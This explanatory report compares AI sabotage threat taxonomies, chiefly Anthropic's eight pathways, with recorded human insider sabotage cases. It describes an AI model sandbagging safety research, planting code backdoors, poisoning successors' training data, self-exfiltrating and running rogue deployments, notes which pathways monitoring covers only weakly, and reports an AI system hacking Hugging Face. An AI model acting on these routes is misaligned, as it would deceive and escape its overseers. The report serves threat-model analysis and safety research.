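# Testing AI sabotage threat taxonomies against recorded human insider sabotage cases

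## What current AI sabotage categories cover

An insider is a person or an AI system with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, data or decisions. Sabotage is the use of that access to damage, corrupt or misdirect the organisation's work. Laboratory staff, engineers, system administrators and intelligence analysts have all used their access against their employers, and court files and official inquiries describe their methods in some detail. Sabotage by AI systems is a newer concern. Companies now let these systems write code, run experiments, prepare data and draft advice, sometimes with little human review, so they can do many of the things a trusted employee can.

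The underlying fear is misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on goals its developers or users did not intend. Nobody can examine every harmful act a misaligned system could take, so developers and outside evaluators have published threat taxonomies, which are lists of categories that aim to cover the ways a given kind of harm could come about. Some of them base a safety argument on the list. The *Risk Report* (2026), released in February by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the clearest example. It describes eight "pathways" from AI misbehaviour to catastrophic harm and argues against each in turn. Anthropic expects the eight to be "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against every one of them would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe in general.

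If a serious kind of sabotage is neither on the list nor close to anything on it, the company can rule out all eight pathways and still have the problem. Recorded cases of human sabotage are one way to look for such gaps, because the people involved were not trying to fit anyone's categories. One hypothesis is that lists drawn up with AI laboratories in mind leave out the slow corruption of data, collusion between insiders, and the abuse of maintenance roles (positions trusted to repair, update or look after a system), though some of the cases count against it. The answer depends heavily on the exact wording of the categories, including what they mean by "sabotage".

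Anthropic's February definition of sabotage is narrower than the ordinary one in one respect. It covers a model that uses its "affordances" (roughly, its permissions and tools) to exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decision-making, but only where this raises the risk of a later catastrophe. This excludes some ordinary sabotage, such as a researcher ruining a colleague's experiment out of spite. The definition is also broader than the ordinary one because it includes harm that a model causes inadvertently, including through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview excluded honest mistakes but still covered harm caused as a side effect of a misaligned act.

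Misalignment is a broader idea than sabotage. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot version of these reports, it chose the word "sabotage" partly to exclude milder faults, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Its August 2026 definition, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and if it could plausibly influence what the model produces. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned on one task and unobjectionable on the next, which is similar to how most human saboteurs behaved at work.

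Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out threats in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role. It would therefore not cover an employee colluding with an AI system to wreck a project, unless the employee's part was minor.

### The eight pathways

The February report rates each pathway on several scales, including frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave for catastrophe to follow) and complexity (the difficulty of the hardest single action involved). Anthropic also grades how much assurance each mitigating factor provides as strong, moderate or weak. The last column below gives the grade for monitoring and related safeguards, where "weak" means these safeguards add little to the case for safety. Pathways marked "varied" or "high" are not necessarily more dangerous, since a pathway that requires constant misbehaviour also gives the company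 more chances to notice it.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Example | Frequency | Complexity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do safety work worse than it can, in many small ways | Buggy code, fake data, weak ideas pursued at length | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Damage safety work through a few well-chosen acts | Tampering with a key experiment so that its result reverses | Low | High | Moderate |
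| Code backdoors for later models | Leave hidden weaknesses in the company's software | A security hole that a future model could find and staff would miss | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Alter the data from which a successor learns | Slanted examples from a model that writes training material | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Copy a model out of the company and keep it running | A copy on an outside server that pays for its own computing | Low | High | Moderate |
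| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Run a copy inside the company with reduced safeguards | An unmonitored instance on the company's own machines | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Commit similar acts at another company that trains advanced AI | Corrupted experiments at a rival that uses Claude | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | Shape the information that reaches officials | Choosing what advisers see so that policy favours the model's interests | High | Moderate | Weak |

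The top two rows cover diffuse and targeted sabotage of safety research. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. In the diffuse version, each failure looks like ordinary incompetence, such as a wrong answer about what is causing a bug, and the damage accumulates. Anthropic judged in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or build a particular safeguard, because people still took part in every critical stage of the work. Its estimate in the pilot had been a tripling. In the targeted version, the model acts only a few times, but anyone who saw one of these acts directly would recognise it as misaligned. The categories therefore differ in both how often the model acts and how blatant each act is, so an insider who falsifies results blatantly and constantly for years fits neither one well.

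A backdoor is a hidden feature in code or a model that gives someone access or control later. The pathway covers only backdoors that serve a future misaligned model. A hidden weakness that serves a human outsider or the saboteur personally involves the same kind of tampering, but not the purpose Anthropic describes. Similarly, the pathway covers data poisoning only in the training data of successor models. Anthropic expected that changing a successor's goals would take far more poisoned data than a model could produce in a single session, so it relied heavily on the absence of any sign that Claude Opus 4.6 wanted such a result.

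Anthropic's list partly covers data corruption in two places. Poisoned training data is a separate pathway, and "reporting fake data" is among the examples of diffuse sandbagging. The wording does not clearly cover corruption of records that are neither training data nor part of safety research, such as the measurements, test results and logs an organisation depends on from day to day.

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or another model's, to a computer outside the developer's control. Anthropic considered the stakes fairly limited compared with most other pathways, because it thought an escaped Claude Opus 4.6 would struggle to fund itself and that catching an attempt might do more good than a successful one would do harm. A rogue internal deployment is an unauthorised instance of a model running inside the company. If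 the instance lasts less than a few days, Anthropic counts it as targeted sabotage of research instead.

The remaining two pathways are defined by where the sabotage happens. One covers the same acts as the earlier pathways, but at other developers with the resources to train frontier systems. Anthropic treats it briefly and calls it more speculative. The other covers decision sabotage in major governments, in which a model shapes the information and ideas that reach decision-makers so that they decide in ways that suit it. A model could also give slanted advice to a company's board, and Anthropic's general definition of sabotage mentions an organisation's decision-making, but no pathway specifically covers a misled board.

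Most of the list concerns Anthropic itself, because the company expects its models to receive their most powerful permissions there first and thinks sabotage there could do most to change the course of AI development. Anthropic had argued in the pilot that governments made up a large majority of the remaining risk. It also acknowledged that it is less able to measure or manage what happens at other customers, who can connect Claude to whatever tools they like. The list therefore has no entry for a forensic laboratory, a factory or a lottery operator. This is a reasonable choice in a document about catastrophe, but it means that many human cases can match a pathway's method but not its setting.

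Collusion has no entry of its own either. Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic argues that copies of Claude had little opportunity to coordinate, because a complex plan would have to spread through ordinary text channels, and over several days an employee or automated monitor would probably find it. The report thus treats cooperation among copies as a condition that could weaken the safeguards against all eight pathways. Whether this treatment is adequate depends on how much a second insider changes what a saboteur can do, and human cases offer some evidence on that.

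The ratings suggest that the safety case is thin for rogue internal deployment. Anthropic rated monitoring "weak" three times. For diffuse sandbagging and for decision sabotage in governments, it compensated with evidence, which it rated strong, of what it calls lack of propensity, meaning that the model has no goals that would lead it to misbehave so persistently. For rogue internal deployment, it rated that evidence only moderate, and the summary of ratings lists no other moderate or strong factor supporting the safety case. The pilot had listed one, the model's limited ability to carry out complex actions on internal infrastructure, but it was no longer listed by February.

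Other grades fell over the same four months. Monitoring against self-exfiltration went from strong to moderate, and monitoring of decision sabotage went from moderate to weak. Limited dependence on AI for safety research provided moderate reassurance in the pilot but weak reassurance in the later assessment. Anthropic still described the overall risk both times as "very low but not negligible".

### How the list changed

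The pilot, which Anthropic finalised in October 2025, contained nine pathways. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, listed all nine in its review. Eight of them match the later list almost word for word. The ninth was "leaks that sabotage the AI developer", in which a model might put internal messages, strategy documents, technical methods or source code on the open internet. Anthropic reasoned that it would lose its competitive advantage, and that if its success as a company makes AI safer overall, a leak that weakens it makes catastrophe a little more likely. Readers who doubt that premise have less reason to count such a leak as a step towards catastrophe.

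Leaks needed few actions and little skill. Anthropic graded its monitoring for them as weak, because even a handful of leaks could have serious consequences and its precautions did not apply consistently. In a small test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model never sent data out in any of the 11 scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic still concluded that leaking was the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to produce a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from catastrophic harm.

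Anthropic dropped the leak pathway in February 2026 and gave no reason where it introduced the remaining eight. METR (2026) listed the same eight when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. Judging from the pilot, Anthropic may have dropped leaks because a pathway so far from catastrophe fits poorly in a catastrophic risk report. This is a guess, which is weakened by the fact that Anthropic included leaks in 2025 when it already knew how remote the harm was. Self-exfiltration covers the theft of a model's weights, but not leaks of documents, messages or code.

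The removal matters for any comparison with people, because disclosing secrets is among the most familiar things that disloyal employees do. The pilot described Anthropic's investigations of leaks as a deterrent to the company's staff. Disclosure is not always sabotage, since a spy may want the organisation to run undisturbed so that the information keeps coming. But the 2025 list had an obvious place for disclosures meant to damage an employer, and the February list does not.

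In April, Anthropic shortened the list again. For Claude Mythos Preview, it kept six pathways and dropped the two about other developers and governments. This time it gave a reason. The model was not on general release, although some customers had it through a limited research programme, and Anthropic judged that this lowered the risk from outside use enough to leave it out. Anthropic had called nine pathways "sufficiently representative" in October and eight in February, and it now used the same phrase for the six, this time in relation to the risks it intended the document to cover. The phrase has evidently meant representative of whatever was in scope at the time, and a change of scope can remove a category without anyone having shown that it was unimportant.

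Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again includes all eight pathways, but under the heading of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" instead of "sabotage", and with "undermining" replacing "sabotage" in their names. It does not reinstate leaks. The August report covers the individual pathways in about two pages, compared with about ten in February's, so the February text remains the better guide to what each category includes.

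### From a "limited taxonomy" to a sufficient one

Anthropic has made three different claims about the completeness of its list. In the pilot, it wrote that it did not believe the space of such risks was deeply understood, and it declined to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks" was sufficient. It made the narrower claim that for any severe kind of sabotage, listed or not, one could argue that the pilot's evidence had largely dealt with it. This claim relied mainly on general facts about Claude Opus 4, which was unreliable at very complex tasks, was bad at covering its tracks, and seemed unlikely to hold stable dangerous goals. Those facts would also hinder the model on a pathway that nobody had thought of, so the nine listed pathways served more as examples than as the basis for the claim.

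The February report repeats the disclaimer about the "limited taxonomy", but here Anthropic goes on to claim that its pathways, or others with similar risk factors and similar mitigations, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk". Including similar pathways is reasonable, since the same code review might catch a bug planted in a safety tool and one planted in a payment system. But it also makes the claim hard to refute, because Anthropic can always answer that a missing category resembles a listed one. A similar method of sabotage would not justify that answer unless the safeguards that Anthropic cites against the nearest pathway also worked on the case in question.

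Claim 7 of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report is "Threat modeling is sufficient", one of eight numbered claims on which the overall assessment depends. The report divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts: harm that arises naturally through the eight pathways, harm that arises naturally through other routes, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. It uses Claim 7 to justify treating the second part as low. "Threat modeling" is a somewhat broader term than "taxonomy", since it can mean the search for dangers as well as the resulting list. Even so, Anthropic now relies on a claim very close to the one it had twice declined to argue, that its taxonomy is sufficient. The support appears to be largely that a careful search for severe routes produced these eight.

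That is weak support for a claim about what the search missed. thezvi rejects Claim 7, while allowing that the list is useful and even necessary, and compares the problem to testing in machine learning, where developers judge a system on examples held back from its training because success on familiar examples is weak evidence. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight dangers in mind, success against the eight is little evidence that the safeguards would work against an unexpected ninth. The objection is strongest against safeguards tailored to a particular pathway and weaker against the general evidence, since a model with no dangerous goals has no reason to take an unlisted pathway. Human cases are closer to a held-back set than anything Anthropic invented for the purpose, although the people who wrote the list presumably knew about disloyal employees and may have had some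 in mind.

In the same commentary, thezvi also complains that many of the pathways seem to require almost cartoonish villainy, whereas a recent series of failures at OpenAI, which ended in an AI system hacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face, consisted mostly of incidental harm, including accidental corruption of a training pipeline. If such harm is the more likely problem, a list organised around deliberate undermining has the wrong emphasis. Records of human sabotage cannot settle this because they share the same bias, since investigators and prosecutors select for intent.

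Anthropic has already found a gap in another part of its February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered a safeguard against biological weapons misuse had been missing from the platforms where contractors talk to its models. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and it now thinks other, similar problems that it does not know about are more likely. The gap concerned places where harm could occur, whereas the sabotage pathways are a list of methods. It is still a recent example of the company leaving an ordinary working arrangement out of a list it had considered carefully.

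According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded in the August report that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the risk through the eight pathways, but chose "low" out of caution to allow for uncertainty. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither. Reviewers who work only from the report can check its reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover a route to harm that Anthropic missed.

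### Categories from other developers and evaluators

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Benton, Wagner, Christiansen and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed tests for four abilities: steering people towards bad decisions, slipping subtle faults into code, hiding dangerous capabilities during testing, and undermining the systems that oversee AI. The researchers ran the tests on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date, and concluded that minimal precautions were enough for those models. The scheme is of interest mainly because its categories have since changed. Decision sabotage could involve a business decision in 2024, but the later pathway is limited to governments. Sandbagging originally meant concealing ability in a test, whereas the later pathway of that name is about poor work on safety research. Anthropic now discusses concealment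 in tests as something that might distort its evidence.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers developers' internal use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants and notes that METR assessed whole companies instead of single models. METR focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run inside or outside an organisation without its knowledge or control. A companion summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), reports that METR examined 44 incidents of misalignment and found that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

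METR put "indirect undermining of human control" outside that assessment. On a natural reading, this phrase means harm that an agent does through its assigned work, without setting up any unauthorised operation. Of Anthropic's eight pathways, METR's focus corresponds most closely to self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, and the exclusion would rule out most of the others. It would also rule out most human sabotage, since disloyal employees usually do the damage while doing an ordinary job. METR named the omission and did not offer rogue deployment as a stand-in for every kind of sabotage, so the omission is not a defect in its report. However, a finding that rogue deployments are fragile is not evidence about an agent that falsifies results in its assigned job.

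OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their safety frameworks around capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "research categories", which are areas that OpenAI thought could lead to severe harm but that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. They include sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, and undermining safeguards. Under the last, OpenAI mentions collusion with overseeing models and planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code over time. Published categories therefore include collusion between AI systems, although Anthropic gives it no pathway. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for what it calls instrumental reasoning. At these thresholds, a model might understand its situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out the model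 undermining human control.

Human cases are a weak test of categories this broad. Almost any saboteur understood the situation and acted stealthily, and most undermined some safeguard, so nearly every case would fit somewhere and the fit would reveal little. Anthropic's pathways specify what the insider damages, where, and sometimes for whose benefit. A case can more easily fail to fit these narrower descriptions, so they are the more useful list to test.

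## How recorded insider cases can test the categories

Governments and universities have been collecting insider cases for more than twenty years, mostly to advise employers on prevention. Their collections describe who commits sabotage, how they do it, and how employers find out. None is a random sample of insider sabotage, which limits what a comparison with Anthropic's eight pathways can show.

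### The American study of computer sabotage

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, jointly ran the main American project. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in American critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, telecommunications and public health. The researchers found the cases in news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations. For each case, they read investigative and court records, interviewed some of the investigators and employers, and answered several hundred questions about it, working backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

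In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the software that supported the company's production onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, a logic bomb deleted the last copy of the software. (A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage when a set condition occurs, such as a date or the removal of a user account.) The company estimated the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

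Many of the other saboteurs resembled him. Technical staff made up 86% of the group, with system administrators the most common at 38%. On joining, 90% of the group had received administrator or other privileged access. A specific event or series of events, most often losing the job, triggered 92% of the attacks, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. By the time they attacked, 59% had left the organisation and only 43% still had authorised access. Some of the rest got back in through accounts that nobody had closed or that they had secretly created.

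System administrators feature prominently in the cases, which suggests that a taxonomy should include the abuse of maintenance roles. However, Keeney and colleagues looked only for computer sabotage, which technical staff are best placed to commit. Insiders corrupted data in 65% of the cases, but that figure does not distinguish one night of vandalism from months of small changes. Collusion seems to have been rare. Other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, but they were mostly coworkers, friends or relatives. They included someone involved in the incident in only 14% of those cases, or about two of the 49 overall. This is some evidence that a taxonomy without collusion is not missing a major category, although the sample would not include pairs who successfully covered for each other.

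The selection rules explain part of these results. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents motivated mainly by financial gain or the theft of information, so it is unsurprising that revenge dominates. They drew partly on court databases, which helps explain why 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. They acknowledge that the cases may not represent those missing from their sources. Employers may not report incidents because the damage was too small to prosecute, they lack evidence, or they fear bad publicity.

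Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, returned to the same material to look for patterns in how sabotage develops. They used only 30 of the 49 cases because the other files did not contain enough information, so sabotage that left a thin file dropped out. They made seven observations:

- All 30 insiders had "personal predispositions", such as a history of breaking rules or serious conflicts with colleagues.
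- All 30 had unmet expectations, such as a promotion that never came.
- 97% had experienced stressful events before the attack.
- 97% had already worried supervisors or coworkers by their behaviour.
- 87% took technical steps beforehand that the organisation missed, such as setting up a backdoor account or failing to make backups.
- 75% created routes into the system that the organisation did not know about.
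- 93% took advantage of weak access controls.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because there is no comparison group. Many employees have disappointments and conflicts at work and never damage anything. Moore and colleagues also warn against generalising confidently from this sort of case comparison. The observation about technical steps is the most useful one for testing a taxonomy. An administrator who stops making backups may have done the decisive part of the sabotage well before anything breaks, and a category that describes only the final deletion would not cover that step.

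Later counts are larger but less detailed. A presentation by Carnegie Mellon University (2006) gives 116 cases, of which 54 involved sabotage, 44 fraud and 40 theft of intellectual property. These add up to 138, so some cases have more than one label. According to Security Magazine, the university's Software Engineering Institute has reviewed more than 800 insider cases.

The share of sabotage also varies widely between collections. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research in the field, lists a study of the finance sector with 4 sabotage cases out of 23, a study of government with 12 out of 36, and a 2012 collection with 27 out of 51. (The last two sabotage counts include cases that combined sabotage with theft or fraud.) The differences probably reflect what each team was looking for as much as the industries themselves. The 2012 collection also has six cases of a "miscellaneous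 character". Anthropic's list has no such category, so a case of that kind has to fit one of eight specific descriptions or go unclassified.

### Process corruption in the British cases

The British government's Insider Data Collection Study (2013) covers insiders of every kind. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), produced it. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide for employers, draws on the study and reports that many of the insiders had worked for their organisation for some years before they acted. NPSA quotes the study as finding that 76% of cases were self-initiated, meaning that the person saw an opportunity after taking the job, and only 6% involved deliberate infiltration. The typical British insider was thus a current employee who decided to act after joining, whereas most of the American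 saboteurs had already left their organisations.

The British guide also has a category that the American sabotage study lacks, "process corruption", in which an employee illegitimately alters an internal process for their own ends. The guide lists it among the more common insider acts. CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) mentions employees who improperly granted loans, licences or permits, often for payment or to help friends and relatives. Under the same heading, it describes a member of Lloyds Bank's fraud department who stole £2.4 million by submitting false invoices over five years.

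In its training material, NPSA separates process corruption from sabotage, which it limits to physical or electronic damage to an organisation's assets. It says process corruption is most often fraud. But the two categories overlap if sabotage includes misdirecting an organisation's work. For example, an official who approves permits for unqualified friends has corrupted the organisation's decisions without damaging any system.

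None of Anthropic's pathways describes that official, who is the decision-maker. The closest, decision sabotage in major governments, involves a model influencing the decision-maker. An AI system with authority to approve payments or code changes would be in a position similar to the official's.

CPNI's examples of sabotage include the case of Vitek Boden, who had worked for a company that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for an Australian council. After he left the company and the council refused to hire him, he tampered with the system and released 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. Another example is a programmer who felt undervalued and changed a couple of lines in the software that controlled his company's finances. The software crashed and the company lost a substantial sum, but the changes went unnoticed because editing that code was part of his job. The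 sewage spill and the crash were both hard to overlook, but the programmer's sabotage would have been much harder to discover if he had made the software slightly inaccurate instead of crashing it.

### Lessons from nuclear security

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) is a deliberate collection of failures. Bunn and Sagan wrote it for managers of nuclear sites, who routinely share reports of safety incidents but have no comparable system for security. Their examples come from intelligence agencies, armed forces, bodyguards, banks, the gambling industry and drug manufacturers. In the first three lessons, they warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, that background checks will solve the problem, or that staff will act on obvious warning signs.

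Some of the guide's cases involve several people. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her in 1984, when the people responsible for her security had concentrated on attacks from outside. In the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, it took two managers to open the vault, so the robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and left with £26 million. Prosecutors charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Keeney and colleagues had recommended a two-person rule for system administrators so that no single insider could release malicious code. The robbery shows that such a rule can fail if someone recruits or coerces both people.

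Collusion therefore looks more important in this guide than in the American figures. But a guide to the worst mistakes will naturally include spectacular ones, so its cases can show only that insiders act together, not how often they do.

### Describing human and AI insiders in the same terms

All these collections concern people, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) proposes a common vocabulary for human and AI insiders. It takes five main variables from known human cases and applies them to AI. Paul Martin is a former head of CPNI, and Sarah Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute.

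Intentionality is the extent to which an insider knowingly does something illicit and potentially harmful. Martin and Mercer look for the equivalent in an AI system's design and instructions, but they also allow for behaviour nobody asked for, such as deceiving people because it helps with an assigned goal. External influence is the extent to which an outsider, such as a hostile state, manipulates, directs or coerces the insider.

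Covertness is how much the insider hides the harmful acts. Martin and Mercer think AI insiders might be harder to catch than people because they work faster, may have trained on every published insider case, and behave in ways that humans find strange. Timing is whether the tendency to do harm develops before or after the insider joins. A model might arrive with a dangerous tendency, or acquire one later through new data, changes to its prompts or deliberate interference. Access is what the insider can legitimately reach, which determines how much harm is possible without obtaining more access. People tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, and an AI system might persuade a manager to grant extra access by claiming that it can't do its work without it.

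The variables overlap, as Martin and Mercer acknowledge, since concealment usually implies some intent. They are also incomplete for testing a threat taxonomy, because they describe the insider but not what the insider damages. Timing covers when the tendency began, not how long the sabotage lasted. No variable covers the number of insiders, so two colleagues plotting as equals would score as low on external influence as one person working alone.

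### Coding a case

To compare cases with the pathways, a coder records six facts about each case. The right-hand column of the table gives these facts for an invented case at a company that tests drinking water.

| What to record | Reason for recording it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider altered | The pathways differ mainly in their targets | The calibration of the testing instruments |
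| The trusted role | To identify abuse of maintenance roles | A technician who services the instruments |
| How long it lasted | To separate slow corruption from a single act | 14 months |
| How many people took part | To identify collusion | One |
| The trigger | To see whether the motive was personal | Her manager withdrew a promised promotion |
| How it came to light | To see which safeguards worked | A customer's own test gave a different result |

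The coder then compares the case with each pathway. The case is a direct fit if a pathway as written describes it, a loose fit if a pathway describes it only after the coder widens the pathway's wording, and no fit if none describes it.

The technician's case fits the diffuse sandbagging pathway only loosely. Her small, deniable errors over many months resemble it, but the pathway is about AI safety research, so the coder has to change the setting. The fit would be direct if she had worked at an AI company and skewed the results of its safety experiments in the same way. If she had instead published her employer's internal emails to embarrass it, her case would fit no pathway, because Anthropic dropped leaks from its list in February.

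A coder can make any category fit any case by stretching it far enough, so the changes allowed must be limited. The coder may change where the sabotage happens and whom it benefits, but not what kind of thing the insider tampers with or how the tampering does harm. Two careful people could still disagree about a borderline case, so when a category fits only loosely, the coder should note which words had to change. The coder should also note any dispute about the insider's intent, because Anthropic's definitions of sabotage have differed on whether honest mistakes count.

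The coder should also ask whether the safeguards that Anthropic cites for the nearest pathway would have caught the insider, since a similar method is not enough to match the case to that pathway. In the invented case, the customer had an independent measurement. Automated monitoring of the technician's work might have recorded every adjustment without revealing that they were wrong.

The test uses a hand-picked set of real cases. They include spoiled experiments at the University of Michigan and the technology company ByteDance, falsified results at a Massachusetts drug laboratory, and planted faults at the manufacturers Siemens and Eaton. The set also includes the backdoor in the XZ Utils software, the rigged Hot Lotto number generator, and the cases of the Akhter brothers, who acted together, and Ana Montes, who corrupted American intelligence advice. The cases have detailed public records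 and together cover research, evidence, software and government decisions. Several were chosen because they appear to involve slow corruption, collusion or the abuse of a maintenance role. Because the set is hand-picked, it can help find gaps in the categories but cannot measure how common those gaps are.

### What a fit or a misfit can prove

A single real case that fits none of the eight pathways would refute a claim that they cover every sabotage tactic, even if a critic had gone looking for that case. A hundred cases that fit would not prove the claim, because the next one might not fit.

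Anthropic's actual claim is weaker, since it covers only "the vast majority of relevant risk" and concerns catastrophe. A case that fits no pathway counts against this claim only if an AI system could use the same method, the method could contribute to a catastrophe, and the existing safeguards would probably miss it. The case of an employee who deletes a customer database out of spite might fit no pathway and still not count against the claim.

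"The vast majority" is also a claim about proportions, which a few counterexamples cannot settle. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a collection has missed, the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, divided by the total number of cases, N:

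chance of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a researcher has 20 cases: eight deletions, five planted faults, three falsified records and four others that are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20%. If the researcher sets aside any one case, its kind will be missing from the other 19 only if it is one of those four. So 4 of the 20 cases would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. If the next case comes from the same source, it should be of a new kind about as often.

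If pᵢ is the share of all cases that belong to kind i, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N independent random draws is the sum over all kinds of N·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is the chance that a new case belongs to a kind absent from N − 1 earlier draws. A researcher can therefore estimate this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen once by N, without knowing the shares or how many kinds exist.

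The estimate requires randomly drawn cases, not hand-picked ones. A researcher who wants variety might choose nine cases of nine different kinds and get an estimate of 9/9, which implies that the next case is certain to be of a new kind. A researcher who collected nine deletions would get 0/9. The selection of cases would produce both results, so neither would be evidence about sabotage. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the kinds, since splitting "deletion" into deleted backups and deleted databases may create kinds that contain only one case.

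Drawing cases at random from court files would solve only part of the problem, because court files include only people who were caught. If there were 500 sudden deletions and 500 slow corruptions of data, and employers caught 200 of the deletions but only 5 of the corruptions, slow corruption would be half of all sabotage but about 2% of the record. A kind of sabotage that nobody ever catches adds nothing to N₁, so the estimate could be zero even if such kinds made up a large share of all sabotage.

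Those numbers are invented, but the evidence suggests a real bias in the same direction. In the cases Keeney and colleagues studied, people usually discovered the attack through a visible irregularity (63%), a system failure (42%) or both. In 71% of cases, people outside the security staff, such as customers, noticed it. Falsified data that stays plausible would often escape this kind of discovery. Bunn and Sagan describe thefts of nuclear material in which nobody had realised anything was missing. Martin and Mercer expect insider activity to be systematically underestimated because organisations "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence".

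Compulsory reporting would help, though perhaps not with slow sabotage. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that large collections of cyber incidents often rely on media reports, which may not represent attacks on critical infrastructure. The study sought better data through freedom of information requests to the British authorities that receive mandatory incident reports. But the reporting requirement applies to incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of an essential service, and an insider can falsify records for years without interrupting the service.

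Detection bias therefore makes it harder to notice that a taxonomy leaves out slow corruption, because the cases that would reveal the omission are the least likely to become public. When one does appear in the record, its rarity there is a poor reason to dismiss it.

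## Spoiled experiments at Michigan and ByteDance

Experiments often fail for innocent reasons, so sabotage is easier to hide in research. A scientist whose cells die, or an engineer whose program crashes, will usually look for an honest mistake first. These two cases, in which the saboteurs worked in a university laboratory and on a corporate AI team, are among the closest human equivalents of the research sabotage that Anthropic describes.

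### Spoiled cell cultures at Michigan

Heather Ames was a graduate student in Theo Ross's laboratory at the University of Michigan, where her research was funded by the National Cancer Institute. In 2009 and 2010, her experiments went wrong in ways that looked like carelessness. *Two counts of misconduct* (Waters and Grant, 2011) reports that she kept making what seemed to be the same mistakes, and when she corrected them, new ones appeared. Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage* lists some of them: swapped lids on her cell cultures, extra antibodies in her western blots (tests that use antibodies to pick out a particular protein), and alcohol in the liquid that fed her cells.

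Most of these problems have an ordinary explanation. Anyone can mix up two dishes or add an antibody twice, so a student has good reason to doubt her own technique before she suspects a labmate.

Ames then ran her experiments in her boyfriend's laboratory, where they worked. This made her technique an unlikely cause, but it didn't prove tampering, because a faulty incubator or a bad batch of chemicals could have made the experiments fail in Ross's laboratory. The changing pattern of errors was harder to explain innocently, because a faulty incubator does not start causing a new kind of failure when someone corrects the old one.

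Ames accused Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory, and footage from two cameras supported her accusation. Accounts differ on her role in the filming. According to Scientific American, she set up the cameras and reviewed the footage herself, but Waters and Grant corrected their article to say that she was not the one who caught him on video. A day after the cameras went up, she found alcohol in her cultures again. The footage showed Bhrigu taking his own experiments out of the refrigerator, coming back with a spray bottle of ethanol, and rummaging inside for 45 seconds. It did not show what he did with the bottle, so the case still depended partly on his confession.

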